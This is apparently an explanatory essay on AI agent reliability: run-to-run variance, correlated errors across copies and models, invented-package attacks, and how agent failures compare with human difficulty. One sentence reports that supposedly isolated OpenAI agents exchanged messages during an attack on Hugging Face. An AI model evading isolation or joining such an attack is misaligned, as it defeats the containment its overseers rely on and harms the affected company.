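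Even a model set to always pick the most probable token can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model adds a huge number of values for each token, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks.

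The Princeton group set the temperature to zero where it could, but reasoning models don't let users set it, so those models ran at their default settings and their results include ordinary random sampling. Bjarnason and colleagues controlled the temperature for all three of their models and found that setting it to zero didn't make benchmark scores more stable. For one combination, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature zero. Temperature zero can also lower accuracy. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both.

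A small difference between runs matters more for an agent than for a model giving a single answer, because everything the agent writes goes into its context window and influences its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs in which a model, at temperature zero, had to add a function to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the function in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

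Repeated runs usually diverge early. With DeepSWE-preview in one scaffold, half of the compared pairs had diverged by the fifth token at normal temperature and by the 56th at temperature zero, both within the first 1 per cent of the run. Most of these splits are probably harmless, since two phrasings can lead to the same fix. Neither scaffold used compaction, in which an agent summarises its history, so the experiment leaves out one likely source of variation. Two runs that summarise the same history differently may diverge again late in a job.

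### Does longer reasoning make errors more random?

If small differences build up over a run, longer runs should have less predictable failures. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this with a standard piece of statistics that splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as variance makes up more of its error.

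In the shop example, score a successful fix as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the success rate. The average squared error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the share of error due to variance is p. An agent can therefore score high on this measure without behaving erratically overall. One that fixes the bug nine times out of ten has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent because its failures, though rare, are nearly all random.

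Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions and SWE-bench bug fixes, for which they recorded which of the program's tests each attempt passed. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions on a question, variance made up a larger share of the error. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Variance still made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

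The paper set off an argument, mostly because it drew conclusions about the dangers of future AI. It suggests that the failures of very capable systems will resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, argues that the paper's measure of incoherence can't support this conclusion, because it could rate a model with almost no error as highly incoherent and would rate a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent. The post also disputes the paper's claims about model size, noting that in one family of models, the larger ones had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions.

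Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, admitted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it. He maintained that larger models were more incoherent in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. But one of those settings is a survey of people's opinions about which beings and organisations are intelligent and coherent, and the other is a small model trained to imitate a mathematical procedure. In the third setting, ordinary language models answered questions. The larger ones were less incoherent than the smaller ones on easy questions, and about as incoherent or more so on the hardest. The revised paper acknowledges that the evidence on size is mixed.

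The result about length holds up better, and RobertM's post accepts that the paper could fairly have reported it. Its cause is less clear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that many questions may have only one or two answers that a short chain of reasoning can make plausible, while a long chain can make more answers plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Hägele and colleagues did not test a mechanism. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes, which would need different fixes.

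The correlation is useful to people who use agents, even without a known cause. If an agent failed after an unusually long run, a new attempt is more likely to end differently than it would after a short one. But when the researchers allowed models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so the correlation doesn't mean that asking for more reasoning makes errors more random.

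The Princeton study found no such simple pattern on GAIA, where some agents had higher outcome consistency on harder tasks and others had lower. The two results are compatible because outcome consistency treats all wrong answers as the same outcome. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question therefore counts as perfectly consistent, while Hägele and colleagues would count the differences between its answers as variance.

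### Do people vary less?

People also give different answers to the same question on different days. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this occasion noise and separate it from the steady differences between people. Its causes include mood, fatigue and the case the person judged just before. They argue that it mostly goes unnoticed because professionals rarely judge the same case twice.

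In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues measured how often human experts repeat their own decisions. They gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that the examiner had already compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger, and 90.1 per cent of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". The examiners repeated their mistakes much less often. They had wrongly matched prints from different fingers four times, and repeated none of these errors. When they had wrongly ruled out a true match, they did so again only 30 per cent of the time. So most of these specialists' errors were random, in the same sense as the agent's one failure in five runs.

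Software developers are even less consistent when they estimate how long a job will take. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), Grimstad and Jørgensen asked seven experienced professionals to estimate 60 tasks over three months, without telling them that six of the tasks appeared twice. Each person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71 per cent on average, and the correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7. This correlation is within the range of intraclass correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues found for agents, although both statistics depend heavily on how varied the tasks are.

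The examiners' 90 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 72 to 92 per cent at which two runs of an agent agree, so the figures don't show that people and agents are about equally consistent. An examiner makes one judgment with three possible results, while an agent may take dozens of steps towards a result that counts only as success or failure. The examiners were also doing their own job, while the benchmark designers chose many of the agents' tasks to be hard for AI systems.

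No study appears to have measured whether agents have "higher variance than humans", though people often say they do. None of the experiments on repeated agent runs described here included people who repeated the same tasks. Such a study would be hard to do because people remember their first attempt. A developer who has already found the discount bug would go straight to it the second time. Researchers can wait until people forget, as with the fingerprints, but this works best for short judgments that resemble many others, and people may change in other ways over seven months. An agent can start again from the same files and instructions, with no trace of the earlier run. Agents may therefore seem unusually erratic partly because anyone can rerun them and see the variation, while a person's variation usually stays hidden.

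People also make errors that appear random, and partly similar factors predict them. The examiners' changes of mind were concentrated on particular pairs of prints, especially borderline ones, and were more common on comparisons they had rated as difficult. Agents' mixed results are also much more common on some tasks than on others. The causes differ, since an agent's result can change with the load on a server but not with lack of sleep.

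Agents benefit more than people from repeating a task and averaging the answers. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess quantities, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then to guess again. Averaging a person's two guesses gave only about a tenth of the benefit of adding a second person's guess, or about a third if three weeks had passed, because the second guess was influenced by the first. Separate runs of an agent don't influence each other this way. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several o4-mini runs, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs. The bias didn't change, however, so averaging can't correct a mistake that every run makes. Actions such as sending a refund can't be averaged, and they may be impossible to undo.

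## Do many copies of an agent make the same mistake?

The third of the five claims is that instances of one model repeat the same mistake, whereas a group of people would make different ones. This claim and the second, that identical runs end differently, can both be true, but for different tasks. In this invented example, five instances of the shop's agent attempt the same three jobs from the same starting files.

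| Job | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Instance 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a misspelt product name | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fix the discount bug | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apply a tax rule that changed last month | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The failure on the discount bug is random, so a second attempt would probably succeed. The failures on the tax rule are systematic because every instance learned the old rule in training, and a sixth instance would fail too.

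Errors are correlated when they coincide more often than they would by chance. Across the whole table, an instance fails 40 per cent of the time. But when one instance fails at a job, the others fail at the same job 83 per cent of the time on average. The instances had no contact with each other, and their errors coincide because one job is hard for all of them.

### How many failures are systematic?

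Repeated runs of real agents show the same mixture. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) ran a bug-fixing agent five times on each of 50 software issues. The agent resolved 20 issues in all five runs, 15 in only some, and 15 in none. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found mixed results across runs for 22.5 per cent of the model and task combinations in Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on one personnel task varied widely over three runs, while the model Doubao scored 0.10 on an expenses task all three times.

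Five failures in a row don't prove that an error is systematic, because an agent with a 20 per cent chance of success on each run would fail all five about a third of the time. The runs may also have failed in different ways. To show that copies make the same mistake, researchers have to look at the answers as well as the scores.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, tried to separate guessing from fixed false beliefs. It posed each question twice, with different sets of documents, and calculated the ratio by which an error on the first version raised the probability of an error on the second. A ratio of 1 would mean the errors were independent. The ratio was 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for Gemini, and *MortarBench* concluded that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs.

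The ratios alone don't support that conclusion. Suppose a model guessed at random on a tenth of the questions, getting half of those wrong, and answered the rest correctly. It would hold no false beliefs, yet its ratio would be 19. A high ratio shows that errors are concentrated on certain questions, but not whether the model is guessing on those questions or holds false beliefs about them.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, examined models' answers to school maths problems, varying the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls. Half are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. The correct number of blue golf balls is 24, but gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, answered 12. About 82 per cent of its failures on this problem occurred when the fraction was 2/7, and it rarely failed with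 most other fractions. A single value also accounted for 86 per cent of a Qwen model's failures on one problem and 81 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on another.

The researchers let each model answer a problem several times and took the majority answer. As they raised the number of votes, the remaining failures became more concentrated on a few inputs, because voting removed the random errors and left the systematic ones. The three models were small and worked without tools, so the percentages may not carry over to large agents. The concentration can also make failure rates easier to estimate. After using a few failures to identify which values caused trouble, the researchers sampled those values more often and corrected the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this gave an equally precise estimate with 156 times fewer queries than even sampling.

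### The arithmetic of scale

Correlation matters little to someone who runs one agent once, but a great deal to someone responsible for a thousand. Suppose a thousand shops each ask a copy of the same agent to make the same change. Let n be the number of instances, p the failure rate of each, and r the correlation between the failures of any two. The variance of the number of failures is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

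If n instances of an agent each fail with probability p, independently of one another, the number of failures has variance np(1 − p). If the failures of any two instances have correlation r, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of instances adds rp(1 − p) to that variance.

With 1,000 instances and a failure rate of 2 per cent, the average is 20 failures whatever the correlation between instances. If the correlation is 0, the standard deviation is about 4, so there will nearly always be between 10 and 30 failures. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 44.

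Very few systematic errors can produce a correlation of 0.1. An agent that always fails on one job in 500, and has a 1.8 per cent chance of failing on each attempt at the others, has an overall failure rate of 2 per cent and an r of about 0.1. About 18 of the thousand shops get a bad result on each of the other 499 jobs, but all thousand get one on the job that always fails. A developer who tested the agent on 100 randomly chosen jobs would have an 82 per cent chance of missing that job.

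In this example, r is the intraclass correlation, the same statistic that Mustahsan and colleagues measured. All their values were at least 0.30, so assuming 0.1 is not extreme, although their questions were much harder than a job with a 2 per cent failure rate.

The correlation also depends on what the copies are doing. If the thousand instances work on unrelated jobs, their failures will be close to independent even though their weights are identical, and the total will stay near 20. Their errors coincide when their inputs have something in common, such as the same new tax rule. Replacing the model is an exception, since a worse version can raise every instance's failure rate at once, whatever each is working on.

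### The same invented package

In the best-documented repeated error, language models recommend software packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that developers install by name from public registries. If models keep recommending the same invented name, an attacker can register it, upload malicious code under it and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

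*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated an earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024. In the earlier study, researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43 per cent of the prompts, and never came back for 39 per cent. Systematic and random errors were therefore both common, with fewer cases in between.

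Churilov gave five newer models about 40,000 programming prompts each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. He asked each prompt only once, so his data can't show how often a model would invent the same name again on the same prompt. But the five models had 104 invented names in common. An earlier version of the paper counted 127, but some of those turned out to be correct names of modules inside real packages.

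The 104 names that all five models invented are under 5 per cent of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 42 per cent of the times that any of the models mentioned an invented package (2,699 of 6,363). Most invented names come from only one model, and the earlier study likewise found that 81 per cent did.

This may explain why *WildCode Revisited* (2025) concluded the opposite, that newer models invent one-off names. It examined 403 Python modules in the answers of five models and found that 47 did not exist. A sample of that size can easily miss names that recur only once in several hundred prompts.

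Churilov suggests that models may have learned the same loose or informal names from the same tutorials, or that they may extend a naming convention to cases where it doesn't apply. Either cause would affect models from different companies. He did not test agents, which have a partial safeguard. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and can look for the right one. This safeguard fails once somebody has registered the name, because the installation then succeeds. Within six months, real packages existed under about 1 per cent of the invented names, and at least one contained malware.

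### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A manager worried about copies might get a second opinion from another company's model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such opinions are by comparing models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if models picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

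Models from the same company agreed more often than others, but so did pairs of accurate models, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike. Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct.

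Random picking is a lenient comparison, though, because question writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and two people with nothing in common might choose the same one. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) therefore used the other models in their sample of 38 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would coincide. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining correlation was around 0.14. Part of this correlation still arises because some questions are harder for every model.

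Tieman and Markou also found a way to predict which models fail together without using data on their failures. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, as in a zip file, and measured how much space the patterns shared by the two texts saved. After they corrected for how often each character occurred, the most similar pairs had a failure correlation of 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. This measure could help someone choose a second model, though even the least similar pairs did not fail independently.

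*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The chance level depends on what this figure measures. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models that picked at random among the three wrong options would score 67 per cent on average.

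In a study by Manrique and colleagues, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 74.6 per cent for the average model and 90.5 per cent for the best. They conclude that voting "does not help" because the best model alone did better, but the vote was a clear improvement for anyone who didn't know in advance which model was best. Correlated errors made the vote less accurate, since 15 voters who were each right about 75 per cent of the time and erred independently would reach the right answer on about 98 per cent of questions.

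All the models got the same question wrong in only five cases. At least one of these questions referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, so legal knowledge alone would not have been enough to answer it. In two others, the correct option was a "both" or "none" answer, and the models tended to choose more specific options instead.

Correlated judgments can also do harm even when no single error is large. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of that gap is justified, because all the firms had the same job description and some applicants suited it badly.

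### The forecasting study

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. He defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as effectively "a single oracle with noise".

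This measure subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, so it produces high correlations even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose two people ignore the questions and independently write down random numbers with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 points. When an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and when it doesn't, both are too high. If half the events happen, the correlation between their errors is 0.86. So the 0.77 does not show that the models share a way of thinking, though they may. On average, all three overestimated how likely events were, which points to some common bias, but forecasts that stay too close to 50 per cent would also be too high on average when most events don't happen.

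Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated. He takes the human range from a 2014 publication by Mannes and colleagues, not from his own study, which recorded only the Metaculus community's combined prediction. The two figures are comparable only if the human errors also included the shared outcome. If they did not, much of the gap could come from the difference in formula. Spiro's conclusion has little support until someone tests it fairly by applying the same formula to individual people and models on the same questions.

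### Errors that spread by contact

In all of these studies, the models answered without contact with each other. Their errors coincided because of shared weights, overlapping training data or the same difficult question. Agents that work together can also pass errors on. One instance might randomly misread a price and write the wrong figure in a file that forty others use. All forty then make the same mistake, although each would probably have read the price correctly. Even agents that are supposed to be isolated can exchange messages, as OpenAI agents did in July 2026 during an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

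The two causes call for different precautions. Keeping the instances apart prevents an error from spreading but does not correct the tax rule that every instance learned wrongly. Students can likewise share an error because their textbook is wrong or because they copied from each other, and separating their desks can stop only the copying.

Errors can also spread from models to people. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but this could be because both were moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, he found no clear influence. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it could easily have missed a modest influence.

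### Do people make the same mistakes as each other?

Engineers once hoped that independent people would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Without communicating with each other, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor (described in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. A later analysis found that a few kinds of fault, mainly in certain geometric calculations, caused most of the shared failures.

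The students all worked from the same specification, and many had probably learned similar methods. A difficult specification can lead people who have never met to make the same mistake, just as badly placed railway signals misled many different drivers.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification. Forty-eight passed the same kind of entrance test as the students' programs, which required handling 200 random cases without an error. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so shared errors seem to have at least one cause in common among people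 and agents.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. About 68 per cent of all trios never failed. But if the errors had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in the million inputs. On average, a trio failed on about 30 per cent of the 429 inputs, which is possible only if many of the 48 programs often failed together.

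The two experiments do not show whether agents' errors are more correlated than people's. Both reject independence, but their test statistic also depends on the number of programs and how often each fails, so a higher value would not necessarily mean more correlated errors. The agents may also have seen discussions of this famous specification in training.

The human comparison also leaves out exact copies, because no two programmers are identical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by vote in groups of three or five. On average, voting achieved 43 to 44 per cent of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. The figure was less than 30 per cent when all the solutions in a group came from one model. Changing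 the programming language or the wording of the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

People also gain less from asking themselves a question again than from asking someone else, as Vul and Pashler's guessing experiment showed. An employer who hires a second employee gets a different person, but starting a second instance of an agent runs the same model again.

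## Do agents fail on the tasks people find hard?

All five instances of the shop's agent failed on the new tax rule. A developer who had watched one fail could have predicted the rest, but predicting the failure before any instance tried would have been more useful. People make such predictions about a new colleague by considering how hard the job is. A programmer who can rewrite the checkout can presumably correct a product name, and will probably fail at a job that most programmers fail at. The fourth claim is that this reasoning doesn't work for agents. Some people go further and say that the difficulty of a task for AI is uncorrelated with its difficulty for people.

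### Measuring how hard a task is for people

Researchers measure how hard a task is for people by how many succeed, how long they take, or how hard they rate it. These measures can conflict. Correcting a misspelt name on 2,000 product pages by hand might take all day, but almost nobody would fail. Few developers might find a subtle bug, but those who do might fix it in ten minutes. Ratings may also be wrong if the people giving them haven't tried the task.

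If people solve every task in a set, their success rates also don't show which tasks were harder for them, so there is no order of difficulty to compare with an agent's. Completion times, another measure of difficulty, often leave out the people who gave up.

### Measuring whether two systems fail together

Two systems that both fail often will sometimes fail on the same task by chance. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues corrected for this with a measure called error consistency:

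error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of tasks on which both systems succeed or both fail. Expected agreement is what that share would be if each system kept its success rate but their failures were independent. Suppose two systems each succeed on 80 per cent of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would succeed on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of tasks and both would fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so expected agreement is 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 70 per cent of tasks, their error consistency is only (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, because their success rates account for nearly all of the agreement.

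Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency in image recognition. The neural networks they tested tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but their error consistency with people was only slightly above zero.

Error consistency can be low just because one system is much better than the other, even if the better one fails only on puzzles that the other also fails. If a person solves 54 per cent of a set of puzzles and a model solves 89 per cent, their results must differ on at least 35 per cent of the puzzles, so their error consistency can't be higher than about 0.25.

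### Failures on easy tasks

A lower success rate also doesn't show that agents and people find different tasks hard. In *Repairs in a Block World*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024) asked people and models which of ten blocks a written instruction referred to. People chose correctly 68 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 30 per cent. The same gap would appear if both found the same instructions hard and GPT-4o was worse at all of them. But the paper also reports that the models struggled with references that people found easy.

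In the best-known earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested three families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But even the stronger models made some errors on the easiest questions, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

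In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 15 older benchmarks that researchers regarded as nearly solved. They removed or corrected faulty questions and inspected every remaining error by hand. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions had caused more than half of the apparent model errors, but some real errors remained. In one question, a person stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

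Claude 3.5 Sonnet made another error in problems about school trips. It correctly worked out that the pupils would fill exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738 because a school can't hire part of a bus. It made this mistake about 20 per cent of the time when the correct answer was a prime number. Rounding up is the right last step in most problems of this kind, so the error outwardly resembles the slips of habit that Reason describes.

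These models date from January 2025 or earlier, and their results give evidence both for and against a link with human difficulty. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors on 421 questions from the three simplest maths benchmarks, 4 on 547 harder school problems, and 21 on 268 high-school questions, so within maths its errors increased in the order a teacher would expect. That pattern did not hold across subjects. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning effort, got only 1 of the 268 high-school maths questions wrong but 5 of 195 pronoun questions like the one about the pen.

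In the New York Times Spelling Bee, language models often miss some words that people find easily. Players get seven letters and list words of four or more letters that include one required letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared 39 model set-ups with 10,000 human solvers for each of 58 puzzles. About 91 per cent of people found "data", while the set-ups missed it 94 per cent of the time. People also easily found "papa", "illicit" and "toon", which the set-ups missed more than 92 per cent of the time.

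Thirty of the 39 set-ups used Qwen3 models, and even the best of these found only 23 per cent of the valid words, so they missed most words anyway. But the weakness of these models doesn't explain the whole result. "Data" appeared in five puzzles, so the 39 set-ups had 195 chances to find it, and they found it 12 times. The other nine set-ups used the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and the best of them found 68 per cent of all valid words. Even if these nine accounted for all 12 successes, they missed "data" in at least 33 of their 45 chances.

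The human figures may be too high, because the website offers hints. The models also worked without tools, and an agent with tools can succeed at a task that its model fails alone. For example, an agent with a dictionary file could write a short program that lists every valid word, including "data".

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) comes closest to supporting the claim that what humans find hard and what models find hard are uncorrelated. This meta-analysis combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's short written answers. Hardy measured human difficulty by how closely human scorers agreed with each other, and tested whether this predicted how closely models agreed with the human scorers. The estimated effect was 0.00, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.27 to 0.28.

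The interval is wide because all 890 results concern the same ten exam questions, so there were only ten values of human difficulty to compare. The data are compatible with no link or a modest one in either direction. Disagreement between scorers may also reflect an ambiguous marking guide more than a hard task. Hardy found that models agreed less well with human scorers on reading comprehension questions than on science questions, which again suggests that the kind of task matters.

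### Evidence for a shared order

Tuck and Verma's study of the Spelling Bee also found that models tended to do worse on the words that people missed more often, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 depending on the model. The list of easy words that models missed contains the extreme exceptions among about 2,000 different words.

van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, found a similar pattern with newer models. Each of their 200 test puzzles gives three clues to different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, "advocaat" is a lawyer, an alcoholic drink and the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each puzzle. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, solved 31 per cent of the puzzles that all three people missed and 79 per cent of those that all three solved. GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort solved 72.5 per cent and 95.3 per cent.

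Sol failed more often on the puzzles people found hard. Its failures were almost six times as common on the 43 puzzles that all three people missed as on those that all three solved. Those 43 puzzles make up about a fifth of the set but account for just over half of Sol's errors. Sol still solved most of them, but that doesn't show that it finds different puzzles hard, because a much stronger solver with the same order of difficulty as people would do so too.

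The published figures are detailed enough to calculate the error consistency between a single attempt by a model and a single human attempt.

| Compared with one human attempt | Success rate | Error consistency | Highest value possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another person's attempt | 54% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 70% | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 89% | 0.12 | 0.26 |

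GPT-4.1 solved about as many puzzles as people did, and it agreed with a person almost as well as two people agreed with each other. Sol's error consistency was lower than GPT-4.1's, but so was the highest value it could have reached. Sol reached 46 per cent of its own maximum, and GPT-4.1 reached 31 per cent. Better models don't seem to have moved away from the human order of difficulty on this task. However, the sample was small, and the models were answering short word puzzles without tools.

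METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a stronger link for agents with tools. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took from seconds to many hours. The logarithm of the human completion time accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation in the models' average success rates. This corresponds to a correlation of −0.91, because success fell as the time rose. METR describes the relation for each agent with a curve that can be written as

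probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls on longer tasks. Suppose h is one hour and β is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. It also fails on about 5 per cent of three-minute tasks. This curve therefore predicts occasional failures on easy tasks, so such failures don't show that human difficulty is irrelevant.

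### How fast a gap can close

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. In the April revision of its paper, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation measured 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September.

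On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Many of Astra's failures on these easy games therefore depended on the harness. ARC Prize treats the 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models.

A list made in March of easy tasks that agents can't do would have been out of date by the autumn. The early scores are also weak evidence of how often such tasks occur in ordinary work, because the designers looked for tasks that people could do and AI could not. People solve all the games, so their success rate doesn't vary and can't be correlated with anything.

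### Is "uncorrelated" accurate?

Human and model results are correlated on most of the tasks that researchers have measured. The correlation was modest in the Spelling Bee and on LeGris and colleagues' grid puzzles. Hardy's meta-analysis is compatible with no correlation but can't establish it.

A correlation of this size is still a poor guide to a single decision. Suppose a manager compares two tasks and predicts that the agent is more likely to fail on the one people find harder. If difficulty for people and difficulty for agents both roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.42 means the manager would be right 59 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With METR's correlation, the manager would be right about 86 per cent of the time.

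Much of the difference between METR's result and the puzzle results may come from the range of task lengths. A strong correlation is easier to get when some tasks take seconds and others take a day. If METR's tasks had only a fifth of their spread on the logarithmic scale, and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.91 to about 0.40. Human difficulty would then help predict whether an agent is more likely to fail on a two-day project than on a two-minute job, but it would help much less in comparing two jobs of about an hour each. It may also mislead when the jobs are of different kinds, such as a maths problem and a question about a pronoun.

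### Why the two orders differ

Some things make tasks harder for both people and models, which helps explain why the correlation isn't zero. In the Dutch puzzles, both did better when the answer was a word that appeared often in newspapers. The correlation between word frequency and success was 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people. Both have had more exposure to common words, even though models learned from a huge collection of text and people learned mostly from conversation, school and reading.

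Agents and people can also find different tasks hard because of how often the tasks appear in training text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues argued that because language models are trained to predict the next piece of text, they should do worse on tasks that are rare in their training text. They also expected models to do worse when the correct output is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer.

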